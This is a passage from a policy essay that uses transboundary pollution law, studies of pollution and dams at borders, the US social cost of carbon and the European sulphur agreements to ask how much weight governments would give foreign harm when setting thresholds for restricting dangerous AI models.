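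Supporters answer that a general rule applies to new technology unless states agree on an exception. The duty would also be more practical for AI. Governments worry about promising to police every hacker who routes an attack through a computer on their soil, but they can much more easily identify and supervise the few companies that train frontier models in enormous data centres. A government that rejects the broader duty could still accept one limited to those companies, though there is no evidence yet that the sceptical governments do.

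### Harm that a user chooses to cause

Smoke from the Trail smelter reached Washington State without any act by a third party, whereas an AI model usually does harm because a user decides to misuse it. Developers and their governments will argue that the user is to blame. The tribunal refused to compensate businesses for trade they lost because their customers had become poorer, which shows how readily arbitrators treat harm as too indirect to compensate.

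Yet the court in *Corfu Channel* held Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines, because Albania had itself failed to warn of them. By the same reasoning, a state of origin would be responsible for failing to supervise a developer, whoever misused the model. The misuse may even be part of the foreseeable danger, if the developer's own tests show that the model would help an attacker.

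Compensation is harder to obtain than a finding of violation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. The court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted the killings. Leakage creates the same difficulty with AI. If an attacker could have used an equally capable model from another country, the victim cannot easily show that stricter rules in the first country would have prevented the attack. A state could then violate the duty and owe no compensation, so it would have little financial reason to lower its threshold.

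### Few states sue

States rarely enforce the no-harm principle against one another. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout across Europe, no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union. A government that sues may later face a similar suit over its own industries, and may need the other state's goodwill on other matters. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction.

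Governments have reasons to comply with a rule even when no one is likely to sue. Officials and diplomats cite the rule in negotiations, and impact assessments became routine without a lawsuit over each project. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without the consent of the states whose conduct the opinion concerns. Victims whose governments prefer not to act can bring private suits like *Pakootas*, and compensation funds for AI harm could pay victims without a suit. But an advisory opinion would be unlikely to name a capability level, and a damages award would come too late to set one. The Trail tribunal could set a limit of 0.3 parts per million because Canada and the United States had agreed to let it regulate the smelter.

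## Rivers and smokestacks near borders: measuring how far regulators discount outsiders

The Trail tribunal set limits for one smelter. Rivers and winds carry pollution across thousands of other boundaries where no arbitrator sets limits, so how governments act there indicates how much they care about outsiders when nobody forces them to. Economists test this by comparing pollution that stays at home with similar pollution that leaves. Most studies find that authorities are laxer when outsiders suffer the damage, although the size of the difference varies a lot and some comparisons find no difference.

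### Rivers that leave a country

Rivers are convenient for this test because they flow one way. A country that treats its sewage just above a border pays the full cost, while the neighbour downstream gets most of the benefit. A government indifferent to its neighbour would therefore treat less sewage there than in the interior.

*International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (Sigman 2002) compares pollution in international and domestic rivers, using readings from a United Nations network of monitoring stations. The evidence of neglect concerns biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of the oxygen microbes use as they break down waste. Between 1979 and 1996, 291 stations reported it, 96 of them on rivers that cross or form a national border. According to a companion paper, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002), this pollution comes largely from sewage and can travel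 far enough downstream to affect a neighbouring country.

Sigman concluded that free riding (leaving the neighbours to bear the damage) may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. *'Optimal' pollution abatement* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2004) reports that the water was dirtier upstream of international borders, and that the problem was smaller at borders within the European Union.

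The main doubt about Sigman's estimates is that countries may differ in other ways that affect pollution. The estimates change when they include country effects, which remove everything constant about a country and leave only comparisons among its own rivers. Countries with many shared rivers may happen to be dirtier for unrelated reasons, in which case the simpler estimates overstate free riding. But the adjusted estimates could understate it. Sigman points out that a country that has to set its environmental policy nationally may be unable to treat its shared rivers differently. If such a government ignored harm to foreigners, it would choose a lax rule for the whole country, and comparing its border rivers with its interior rivers would not reveal the free riding.

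The readings may also mislead, because governments decide where to measure and what to report. An upstream country wants its water to look clean, and a downstream country wants the water it receives to look dirty. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2009) studied reporting to the European Environment Agency between 1965 and 2005. Countries reported more about rivers with an upstream and a downstream state, and monitored less in river basins under greater environmental pressure. EU members reported less than other countries, all else equal. If the same held in the UN network, shared rivers within the EU might look cleaner than they were. Beck and colleagues expect such biases to be worse in data from a more varied set of countries.

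If the European result is real, trade seems to explain little of it. Sigman used data from 73 stations on international rivers to test whether pollution was lower when the upstream country traded more with its neighbour, since trading partners have more ways to reward or punish each other. Outside the Union, doubling trade was associated with about 10% less pollution at stations downstream of the border, but there was no such pattern within the Union.

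Treaties may do more to improve water quality. Köppel and Sprinz compared legally binding and non-binding agreements on European rivers between 1990 and 2007 and found better water quality under the binding ones. But governments may prefer to bind themselves where they already intend to clean up, so the binding agreements may not have caused all of the difference.

### Dams upstream of a foreign country

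Decisions about dams are more like designation decisions than decisions about sewage are, because a government either approves a dam or rejects it. The country that builds the dam gets the electricity or irrigation, and people downstream may lose water, fish and sediment. A government that ignores losses abroad will approve some dams that it would have rejected on a purely domestic river.

Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, tested this with 4,594 large dams in 381 river basins. They divided the basins into 2,725 areas, each within one country, and checked whether water from each area later flows into another country. They controlled for differences between countries and between basins, and for features such as slope, population and position along the river. Areas upstream of a foreign country had about 27% more dams than otherwise similar areas. They also had nearly twice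 the total reservoir capacity, but only 36% more where the border was very close, perhaps because the neighbour then shares some of the dam's benefits.

The result depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, areas upstream of a border have fewer dams than other areas (1.2 on average, against 2.0), partly because they tend to lie further up the river, where less water has collected. With another statistical method, the estimated effect is more than a doubling of the number of dams. When Olmstead and Sigman leave out every subbasin (the land that drains into one stretch of a river or one tributary) that lies in more than one country, about 30% of the total, the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant, but this also discards many of the most relevant places. They have data on the dams that governments built but not on the sites that governments rejected. If borders tend to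 run below good dam sites in ways that average slope does not capture, part of the 27% effect is due to geography.

The number of countries downstream made no clear difference to dam building. A country should find it easier to reach a deal over dams with one neighbour than with several, so Olmstead and Sigman take this as a sign that successful bargaining was rare. They also doubt that cooperation will be easier for global resources, since a river involves few parties and has clear boundaries.

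Olmstead and Sigman found weak evidence that international institutions help. Among the 156 dams with World Bank funding, the increase upstream of a border was about 11%, but the Bank may choose projects that cause little conflict. In a simple comparison, basins with a water treaty showed no less free riding, and if anything slightly more, but countries may sign treaties because they are already fighting over a river or want to build dams on it. To address this, they used other facts about the countries, such as their membership of international organisations, to predict which basins would have treaties. They then found that a treaty roughly cancelled the incentive to free ride, but the estimate was imprecise and the predictors were weak. Only 115 of the basins are international, so more data of this kind will be hard to find.

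### From excess pollution to a foreign weight

None of these percentages is a foreign weight, because excess pollution also depends on how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises. Suppose half of a factory's victims live abroad and the regulator ignores them, so it counts only half the benefit of each further cut in pollution. It will tighten the rules until the next cut costs as much as the benefit it counts. If the cost of a further cut doubles with every extra 10% of emissions removed, the regulator stops 10 percentage points too early. If the cost doubles only with every extra 40%, it stops 40 points too early. The foreign weight is zero in both cases, but the excess pollution is four times as large in the second.

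Gray and Shadbegian come closer to measuring the weight regulators give to outsiders, because they compare how emissions respond to benefits in the plant's own state with how they respond to benefits elsewhere. They studied 409 American pulp and paper mills between 1985 and 1997. State officials carry out most inspections and write most permits, so a state can be stricter with some mills than with others. For air pollution, Gray and Shadbegian used a model of how smoke disperses to estimate the deaths each mill's emissions would cause, and converted the deaths into dollars. Avoiding a ton of sulphur dioxide was worth about $1,400 on average, in 1990 dollars, and much more near large populations.

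Mills whose pollution would do more damage emitted less. A typical increase in the benefit of a cleanup (one standard deviation) was associated with 16% less sulphur dioxide, but only 6% less if the people who benefited lived in another state. Gray and Shadbegian conclude that benefits outside the state had about a third of the effect of benefits inside it. For particulates the figures were 11% and 7%, which suggests a fraction nearer two-thirds. The results for water pollution were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. In an earlier version of *Optimal Pollution Abatement*, with about 300 mills, people in other states counted half as much as those at home. Together, these results suggest that regulators give outsiders between a third and two-thirds of the weight they give residents, with no strong reason to prefer a particular number.

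The weight given to outsiders also depended on politics. Gray and Shadbegian scored each neighbouring state by how often its members of Congress voted for environmental laws. Benefits in high-scoring states reduced sulphur dioxide by 13%, most of the effect of benefits at home, while benefits in low-scoring states did not reduce it. Outsiders therefore seem to count for more when their representatives can complain effectively to the federal government.

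There are two main reasons to be careful with these estimates. First, the simplest test did not find the expected effect. Mills within 50 miles of another state emitted no more sulphur dioxide than other mills, and emitted fewer particulates. The test may have been too crude, since about two-thirds of the mills were that close to a state line. An earlier analysis with a five-mile limit did find more pollution near borders. Second, it is unclear whether officials caused the pattern. Mills whose emissions would do the most damage polluted less, even though they received fewer air inspections. People who live near a mill may put more direct pressure on the company than people across the state line do. The estimated weight would then partly reflect the company's attitude to its neighbours.

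The study also measures the weight only for people in other American states. It has no dollar estimate for Canadians and records only whether a mill is within 50 miles of Canada. Those mills emitted less sulphur dioxide than others and faced more enforcement over air pollution, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators ignored harm to Canadians. But they discharged more oxygen-depleting waste into water and received fewer water inspections. Gray and Shadbegian connect the lower sulphur dioxide to the political dispute over acid rain, which led to an air quality agreement between the two countries in 1991. An agreement on the Great Lakes had covered water pollution since 1972, so an agreement alone does not explain the difference. Acid rain was a prominent grievance in Canada, unlike paper mill waste, and that may matter more.

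### Borders inside a country

Borders between countries rarely move, and countries differ in many ways that are hard to measure. Researchers can find cleaner comparisons inside a single country, where the government redraws local boundaries or changes the rules for every province at once.

*Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) uses the splitting of Brazilian counties to study river pollution near borders. When a county splits, a stretch of river that was in the middle of its territory can end up near a border. The paper compares pollution at the same place before and after the split, allowing for each location's own trend. Olmstead and Sigman list this study among those that find more water pollution near internal borders. Geography cannot explain the change, because the river stays where it is. However, a new county also gets its own administration and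 perhaps a growing town to house it, and either could increase sewage.

In 2001, China's central government ordered the provinces to reduce pollution. Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied industry in counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. They compared each province's most downstream county with its other counties, before and after the order, and checked whether any change was concentrated in water-polluting industries. After 2001, the most downstream counties had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties. The order had led provinces to shift some of their pollution towards their neighbours.

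The 20% figure measures industrial activity, so pollution itself could have risen by more or less. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, and counties further downstream are often closer to ports. Cai and colleagues' method controls for a general export boom in those counties, but it would not control for one that especially benefited polluting industries such as paper or textiles.

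The Chinese central government later began to judge local officials, who depend on their superiors for promotion, partly on pollution at river borders. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, found that the pollutants named in the new criteria declined at those borders, while other measures of water quality did not improve. Officials who had neglected their neighbours could evidently do better on the measures that affected their promotion.

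Evidence from the United States is similar. Gray and Shadbegian cite a study by Helland and Whitford in which factories in counties on state borders released 18% more pollution into the air and 10% more into water than factories elsewhere. But many state borders follow rivers, and factories may choose riverside sites for other reasons. In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec found worse air in metropolitan areas divided among more local governments. They used natural features of the landscape to predict the number of governments, which makes it less likely that the result arose because pollution or its causes shaped the boundaries.

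### What provinces can reveal about states

The Brazilian and Chinese studies make better comparisons than the international ones, but they are weaker evidence about how states treat foreigners. Neighbouring provinces share a national government, which can overrule them, move money between them or, as in China, decide whether their officials get promoted. States have no such authority above them. Residents of neighbouring provinces are also fellow citizens and may have relatives across the border. If provinces neglect their neighbours despite these ties, it is more plausible that states would neglect foreigners, but the provincial studies cannot show how much they would do so.

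Regulators probably discount harm across national borders more than harm across borders within a country. In the paper mill study, out-of-state victims counted for little unless they had strong representation in Congress, and foreigners have none. But the Canadian results suggest that the discount isn't always larger for foreigners. A foreign government can negotiate an agreement, threaten retaliation or make a pollutant a diplomatic issue, which a small county downstream mostly can't do.

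If the host country in the worked example gave foreigners a weight of a third, its threshold would fall from about 7.5% to about 2.1%. That would still be twice the global threshold, but it would close most of the gap. The weight comes from neighbouring American states and from one pollutant in one industry, so the result is better treated as an optimistic case than as a forecast.

### From pollution to AI thresholds

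These studies don't estimate how much weight regulators give to AI harm abroad, and their method would be hard to apply to AI. They all depend on an authority treating places differently, whereas a country normally applies the same AI threshold to every model. Sigman's country effects could then hide free riding completely.

A researcher would have to compare kinds of danger instead of places. They could test, for example, whether a government designates models more readily when the likely victims of misuse are its own residents than when they are mostly foreign. This would require estimates of each model's harm at home and abroad, and enough decisions to compare. Gray and Shadbegian studied 409 mills over 13 years, while only a few companies develop the most capable models. The researcher would also have to distinguish a government that is indifferent to foreigners from one that is optimistic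 about the danger. This is less of a problem in pollution studies because engineers largely agree about what sewage does to a river.

Harm from AI is also more likely than river pollution to return to the country it came from. Sewage released just upstream of a border almost never comes back, so a selfish government has almost no reason to treat it. An epidemic or cyberattack that begins abroad with a country's own model may well spread back to that country. This raises the host's share of the harm and makes its threshold stricter, even if it gives no weight to harm abroad. The evidence from rivers near borders therefore comes from cases where governments are unusually tempted to neglect outsiders.

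On the other hand, a downstream country can test the water at the border and name the country that polluted it, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Governments that cannot trace a harm will find it hard to complain about it, and complaints seem to have mattered a good deal in the American and Canadian cases. If so, regulators could give less weight to foreign victims of AI than to foreign victims of pollution. Reporting serious AI incidents across borders would therefore help, even if it prevented no incident directly.

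The Chinese promotion rules suggest a further problem for any agreement on thresholds. If states agreed to test whether models can help with biological weapons, and judged one another only on those tests, they might become stricter about biology but remain lax about everything else. Beck and colleagues' findings on monitoring suggest that states might also run fewer tests where they expected bad results.

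Finally, all of these studies concern frequent and fairly predictable harm, whereas the worst harms from AI may be improbable and very large. A regulator that gives foreigners a third of the weight it gives residents when it knows that smoke will reach them could give them less when the danger is a 1% chance of a disaster, or more because the disaster would be so large. Official cost-benefit analyses are more direct evidence of this weight, because an agency that writes one has to decide whose losses to include.

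## The social cost of carbon: counting damage at home or everywhere

The social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is the best-documented example of a government deciding whose losses to include. American agencies have used such values since 2008 to estimate what a rule that cuts emissions is worth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Most of the damage from American emissions occurs abroad. The foreign weight is 1 if an agency counts all of the damage and 0 if it counts only the damage at home. The US government has switched between these weights three times since 2017.

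### From $37 to $190, and then no figure

In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that an agency had acted arbitrarily when it valued cuts in carbon emissions at zero. Partly in response, the Obama administration formed a working group of federal agencies to agree on a figure (Rowell 2015, *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*). The group averaged the results of three computer models that estimate how emissions damage farming, health, property and ecosystems. By 2014 its central figure was $37 a tonne, for damage anywhere in the world up to 2300.

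The first Trump administration disbanded the group in 2017, and until 2020 agencies used domestic-only estimates of about $1 to $7 a tonne. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage, at first with an interim figure of $51. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the estimate to about $190.

President Trump disbanded the revived group on 20 January 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate. He instructed them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires, and to count only domestic effects unless a statute requires more. The guidance revoked the $190 figure, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

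Clark also told agencies that have to quantify emissions not to put a dollar value on the damage, because the estimates are too uncertain. But when an agency adds up costs and benefits in dollars, the total leaves out any harm without a dollar value, so current policy can omit climate damage to Americans as well as to foreigners.

### Scope and the discount rate

Those figures also differ because of the discount rate an agency chooses, which is the percentage by which it reduces the value of damage for each year of delay. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at a rate of 2% a year, $52 at 3%, and little more than $1 at 7%.

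The working group estimated in 2010 that between 7% and 23% of the damage would fall on the United States. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, explain that the range combines two methods. The low end comes from one of the three models, which produced an American share of about 7% to 10%. The 23% is the country's share of world output, which will probably shrink over the period covered.

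Multiplying the group's 2013 estimates, as Rowell reports them, by these shares separates the two choices:

| Discount rate | Damage worldwide | Damage in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11 | $0.80–$2.50 |
| 3% | $32 | $2.20–$7.40 |
| 2.5% | $51 | $3.60–$11.70 |

*Dollars per tonne in 2007 prices, assuming the same American share at every discount rate. The $32 figure is equivalent to $37 in 2014 prices.*

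Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% makes the estimated social cost of carbon almost five times as large, while widening the scope from the United States to the world makes it four to fourteen times as large. Scope therefore matters about as much as the discount rate, and possibly much more, although economists have debated discounting far more.

The estimates of 2017 to 2020 changed both the scope and the discount rate. The $7 figure used a 3% discount rate, as did the later $51 figure, so most of the difference between them comes from scope. The $1 figure used 7%. Scope did not cause the rise from $51 to $190, because both figures are global. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% raised the older method's estimate from $51 to $76. At 2.5%, the EPA's newer method gave $120, and lowering the rate to 2% raised that to $190.

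### A power plant rule under both scopes

In 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The EPA expected the rule to cost $7.3 billion in 2030 and to prevent $30 billion of climate damage worldwide. Only $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion of that damage would have occurred in the United States, so the rule's climate benefits exceed its cost only if damage abroad is counted.

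Rowell concludes that the plan would have failed a cost-benefit test with a domestic scope, which is true only if the test leaves out the benefits of cleaner air. Gayer and Viscusi, who favour domestic scope, acknowledge that the EPA also claimed substantial benefits from reducing soot and ozone, and that the plan's overall result did not depend on greenhouse gases.

The same figures show how much weight the government would have had to give harm to foreigners, relative to harm to Americans, for the rule's climate benefits to cover its cost. If 23% of the damage falls on Americans, a weight of about 0.02 is enough. If 7% does, the weight has to be about 0.19. Even 0.19 is well below the weight of one third that American regulators seem to have given people in neighbouring states when they dealt with sulphur dioxide from paper mills.

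### Circular A-4

These choices fall under Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on costs and benefits to "citizens and residents of the United States". They may also examine effects abroad, but must report them separately. Gayer and Viscusi point out that several agencies under Obama departed from this by publishing only the global value of lower emissions.

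The Biden administration replaced the Circular in November 2023, and ExecutiveGov lists the "spatial scope of analysis" among the changes. Effects on Americans remained the normal focus, but an agency could include effects on foreigners in its main analysis if, for instance, they were a useful proxy for hard-to-estimate effects on Americans, counting them might encourage other countries to regulate the same problem, or legal obligations supported doing so. The new version also lowered the standard discount rate to 2%.

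According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. In February 2025 OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 version, which has been the standard since. Three months later Clark cited the 2003 text as the standard for any estimate of climate damage that a statute still requires.

The Circular may matter less than it used to. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that a new requirement effectively replaces the cost-benefit test for new rules with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. It also describes an October 2025 memo that drops the analysis when an agency repeals a rule it considers plainly unlawful. Agencies that weigh only the costs of regulating leave out harm at home as well as harm abroad.

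### The case for counting only Americans

Gayer and Viscusi start from the principle that a policy should be justified by its benefits to the people who pay for it. An American state does not normally count benefits to its neighbours when it decides what to spend. If the federal government wants the state to do more for them, it can offer a grant to cover part of the cost. No foreign government pays part of what the United States spends on cutting emissions, so American regulators have no comparable reason to count the benefits abroad.

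Gayer and Viscusi think the law also supports counting only domestic damage. The purpose of the Clean Air Act is to protect "the Nation's air resources", and the main executive order on regulation refers to the health and well-being of the American people. The Clean Air Act does let foreign governments take part in hearings when American pollution endangers their citizens, but only if they give the United States essentially the same rights. Gayer and Viscusi know of only one American regulatory analysis before those on carbon that counted benefits to foreigners. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included Canadians and Mexicans when it estimated the health effects of uranium milling, but the EPA left them out when it issued its own rule three years later.

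They also make a democratic argument. Voters bear the cost of regulation and have to keep supporting it. If agencies gave foreigners equal weight in every policy, they would redirect a large share of the country's resources in ways that most voters probably do not want. An unelected official who adopts a global figure makes that decision for voters.

This argument explains who should decide better than it justifies giving foreign harm a weight of 0. Gayer and Viscusi accept that Americans may care about famine in Africa or floods in Venice, and that an analysis could reflect this with a partial weight. They expect that weight to be well below 1, since people spend far more on themselves than on charity. They object mainly to choosing full weight without evidence, and call for research on what the weight should be.

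### The case for a wider count

The main argument for a global figure is that it serves Americans' own interests. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so Americans benefit when other countries cut their emissions. If the United States counts damage everywhere, it can ask other countries to do the same. Resources' *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions* describes this argument as familiar and adds that free riding makes reciprocity hard to secure.

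Gayer and Viscusi calculate that the global figure would match what Americans actually gain only if each tonne the United States cuts brought them about 4 to 14 times its direct benefit. Other countries would have to cut roughly 3 to 13 extra tonnes in response, which seems implausible. But a rule can be worthwhile with much less reciprocity. The Clean Power Plan's climate benefits to Americans would have covered its cost if other countries had cut between about 0.1 and 2.5 extra tonnes for each American one, and reaching the lower end of that range would not take much diplomacy.

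There is little evidence of how strongly countries respond to one another's emissions cuts. Gayer and Viscusi find that other countries share no common practice that the United States would be matching by using a global figure. Britain was an early user of the social cost of carbon but later based its carbon values on the cost of meeting its own targets. The European Union let the officials preparing each assessment decide whether to include effects outside its borders. Australia introduced a carbon tax consistent with a global figure but repealed it in 2014, when some politicians complained that no international trading system existed. American cuts could even lead other countries to relax their own efforts, although Gayer and Viscusi think a positive response is more likely. Treaties can make reciprocity more dependable by tying one country's obligations to another's.

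Damage abroad can also hurt the United States. A failed harvest in an exporting country raises food prices for Americans, and droughts or floods can drive migration and conflicts that draw in American forces. The 7% to 23% range does not measure these effects well, because one method uses a model's damage estimate for American territory and the other uses a share of world output. The 2003 Circular refers to both citizens and residents, so even a domestic analysis should include Americans who live abroad. A properly calculated domestic figure would probably be higher than the range suggests, but no one knows by how much.

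Americans may also lose something they value when foreigners die. Dana, in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, observes that agencies' domestic estimates had left out what Americans would pay to prevent climate-related deaths abroad and the loss of great coastal cities. Rowell explains the point by distinguishing scope (where the harm occurs) from standing (whose preferences count). An analysis can give standing only to Americans and still include harm in Bangladesh, if Americans would pay to prevent it. This answers the democratic objection, since the weight on foreigners would come from the voters. Interest in a wider count extends beyond the left. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally about Environmental Policy* makes the case to the American right and finds the question relevant well beyond climate.

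### What the courts have allowed

American courts have accepted both approaches. In 1991 a Canadian mining company complained that the EPA had ignored foreign workers when it restricted asbestos products. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court held that the EPA did not have to consider people outside the United States. Counting only domestic effects made the restriction look better because it left out the costs the restriction imposed abroad.

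In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), manufacturers of commercial refrigerators objected that the department had compared worldwide climate benefits with only U.S. costs. The appeals court found this approach reasonable because emissions do damage worldwide and the manufacturers had not identified any foreign costs that the department had missed. Gayer and Viscusi similarly object to the global figure, arguing that an analysis with a global scope should include global costs too.

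Two rulings in 2020 concerned the same natural gas regulation. In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees oil and gas leases on public land, had limited the amount of gas that companies could leak, burn off or release. It estimated that the rule would cost $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion over ten years and that the captured gas would be worth about half that, but that preventing methane emissions would avoid another $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion of damage worldwide. In 2018 the bureau repealed most of the rule. This time it counted only domestic damage and put the methane benefits at $66 million to $259 million, so the costs exceeded the benefits. A higher discount rate explains part of the drop at the lower end.

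In July 2020, in *California v. Bernhardt*, a federal court in California struck down the repeal, partly because the bureau had replaced a peer-reviewed estimate developed over years with one produced in months without peer review. The court also found that nothing in Circular A-4 required the bureau to exclude global damage. Resources' *The Trump Administration's Regulatory Repeal Agenda Faces Another Setback* examines the court's further statement that economists had "soundly rejected" an exclusive focus on domestic effects. That statement is too strong, since Gayer and Viscusi defend a domestic focus in a leading economics journal.

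Less than three months later, a federal court in Wyoming struck down most of the original rule. It held that the bureau had authority to prevent the waste of gas but had used that authority mainly to regulate air quality. It also held that the bureau should have considered domestic costs and benefits separately, because the rule produced a net benefit only when the global methane figure was used.

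The two courts disagreed about scope and about the bureau's statute, and neither decided how much weight to give foreign harm. An agency that counts harm abroad is safest if its statute clearly allows it. Rowell had warned in 2015 that agencies were adopting the global carbon figure without checking whether each statute allowed it, and that this left their rules vulnerable.

### How agencies value foreign lives

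Carbon is an exception to how American agencies usually treat deaths abroad. Canadians die every year from American air pollution, and Rowell found that the EPA's analysis of its ozone standard gave those deaths a value of $0. If the same risk came from carbon dioxide, a Canadian life would be valued at about $4.7 million in the models behind the social cost of carbon.

Those models don't weight lives equally either. In two of the three, the value of a death depends on average income in the country where it occurs. Rowell compares the results with a typical American figure of $9 million. A Canadian life counts for about half that, and an Indian life, at roughly $90,000, for about a hundredth. Economists often adjust for income this way because poorer people can afford to pay less to reduce their own risks. A figure that counts harm everywhere can still give a death in India very little weight.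 Valuing all lives at the American level would have made the social cost of carbon much higher.

In *Valuing Foreign Lives*, Rowell and Wexler (2014) looked for a principle behind American practice in different areas of law, but Rowell reports in a later essay that they could not find one. Most domestic regulation valued foreign lives at zero, the armed forces treated wounded enemy fighters the same as their own, and disaster aid and court awards fell in between. Officials in one area seemed unaware of what officials in other areas did, and the two researchers often struggled to establish what the practice was.

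Rowell and Wexler propose that the government should, by default, spend as much to protect foreign lives as Americans are willing to pay. This would let domestic voters decide how much weight foreign lives get, without assuming that the weight is zero. But the government would have to measure that willingness with surveys, and people's answers about distant deaths can depend heavily on how the deaths are described. The weight might also be much higher for allies than for rivals, which would be an awkward basis for a safety threshold.

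### What the guidance would imply for an AI threshold

It is unclear whether any agency has analysed an AI rule by separating harm at home from harm abroad. What follows is an inference from the guidance on carbon and other regulations.

An American agency that set a designation threshold under the 2003 Circular would give foreign harm a weight of 0 in its main analysis. In the worked example, the host country's threshold would then be about 7.5%, compared with 1% for the world. If the American share of the harm were 7%, the low end of the carbon estimates, the threshold would be about 10.3%. At the high end, 23%, it would be about 3.4%. The agency would also leave out foreign customers' losses, just as the foreign asbestos workers' losses were left out. The host's share of the cost in the example already excludes those customers' losses.

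The discount rate would matter much less for dangerous AI than it does for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, but a dangerous model could do most of its harm within a few years of release. Damage three years away loses about 8% of its value at a 3% discount rate and 18% at 7%. Whether the agency counted harm abroad would therefore matter more than which discount rate it used, unless it also counted the future generations that a catastrophe might prevent from existing.

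How the agency handled uncertainty could matter even more. Estimates of harm from AI are less certain than estimates of climate damage, so an agency that followed Clark's reasoning might refuse to put a value on the harm. If H then counts as zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100%, and the agency never designates a model. The 2003 Circular offers a better method, break-even analysis, in which the agency calculates how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The threshold formula does the same for probability, so an agency that could not estimate p could still publish the value of p at which a restriction becomes worthwhile and let others judge whether a model exceeds it.

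A global analysis would also have to value foreign lives. Suppose a misused model killed 1,000 people in the United States and 100,000 in India. At the income-based values Rowell derived from the carbon models, the worldwide loss is $18 billion, half of it from the American deaths. If every life counts as much as an American one, the loss is $909 billion. An agency that used the income-based values would therefore set a threshold whose odds are about fifty times those of the globally optimal one, even though its analysis included everyone.

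The reciprocity argument may work better for AI than for carbon. Only a few countries host developers of the most capable models, so each can more easily see what the others do and respond. If every dangerous model that the United States restricted led another country to restrict one equally harmful to Americans, the benefit to Americans would double. The host's threshold would then fall from 7.5% to about 3.9%, even if it gave no weight to harm abroad. An agency could have made this argument in its main analysis under the 2023 Circular. Under the 2003 version, it can still count the benefits that return to Americans, but it would need evidence that other countries would respond.

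This applies only to regulations that go through such an analysis. An executive order like the one on frontier models does not have to, and agencies can often avoid the usual review for rules that concern military or foreign affairs. When the analysis does apply, the 2003 Circular allows an agency to publish a second threshold that includes harm abroad alongside the domestic one. Readers could then see how leaving out harm abroad changes the threshold, but the agency would still base the rule on the domestic one unless Congress required otherwise. Clark's guidance makes an exception for statutes that require an analysis of effects abroad, so a similar requirement in an AI law could keep foreign harm in the calculation when administrations change.

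## The European sulphur agreements and the Montreal Protocol

A law that makes an agency count harm abroad binds only one country, and a later legislature can repeal it. Treaties can tie several countries' limits together. European governments tried this in 1985 and 1994 for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and was the gas released by the Trail smelter. Most of the world did it for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, beginning with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 1974, four Nordic countries had instead agreed to treat harm in one another's territory as if it were harm at home.

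### The acid rain game

By 1971, as Buns recounts in *Making a model* (2022), Nordic scientists had data suggesting that the acid rain in southern Scandinavia came from sulphur emitted elsewhere in Europe. A European monitoring programme later combined measurements with weather data to estimate how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. The result is a matrix of who pollutes whom. An invented example with two countries shows how economists use it:

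| Where the sulphur lands | Emitted by the upwind country | Emitted by the downwind country |
|---|---|---|
| Upwind country | 50% | 5% |
| Downwind country | 30% | 60% |
| At sea or elsewhere | 20% | 35% |

Suppose each tonne of sulphur does $100 of damage if it lands in either country and none if it lands elsewhere. A selfish upwind government would cut emissions until removing one more tonne cost $50, because half of each tonne it emits lands at home. If it gave its neighbour equal weight, it would continue until the next tonne cost $80. The downwind government would stop at $60 if it were selfish and at $65 if it gave its neighbour equal weight.

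Now suppose that the cost of removing another tonne rises by $1 for every thousand tonnes removed. To reach the joint optimum, the upwind country has to remove 30,000 more tonnes and the downwind country 5,000 more. The downwind country then gains about $890,000 and the upwind country loses $425,000, a joint gain of about $460,000. A selfish upwind government would refuse unless its neighbour paid it at least $425,000, which economists call a side payment.

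In 1989 the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler did this calculation for the whole of Europe and called it the acid rain game. With full cooperation, Europe would have cut its sulphur emissions by about 39% and gained roughly 6.3 billion Deutschmarks a year. West Germany and Britain would each have had to cut more than 80% of their emissions, while the Soviet Union, downwind of most of Europe, would have cut hardly any and gained about 1.5 billion Deutschmarks. Britain would have lost more than 300 million, because the prevailing westerly winds carry much of its sulphur abroad and bring little in. A few other countries would have lost small amounts.

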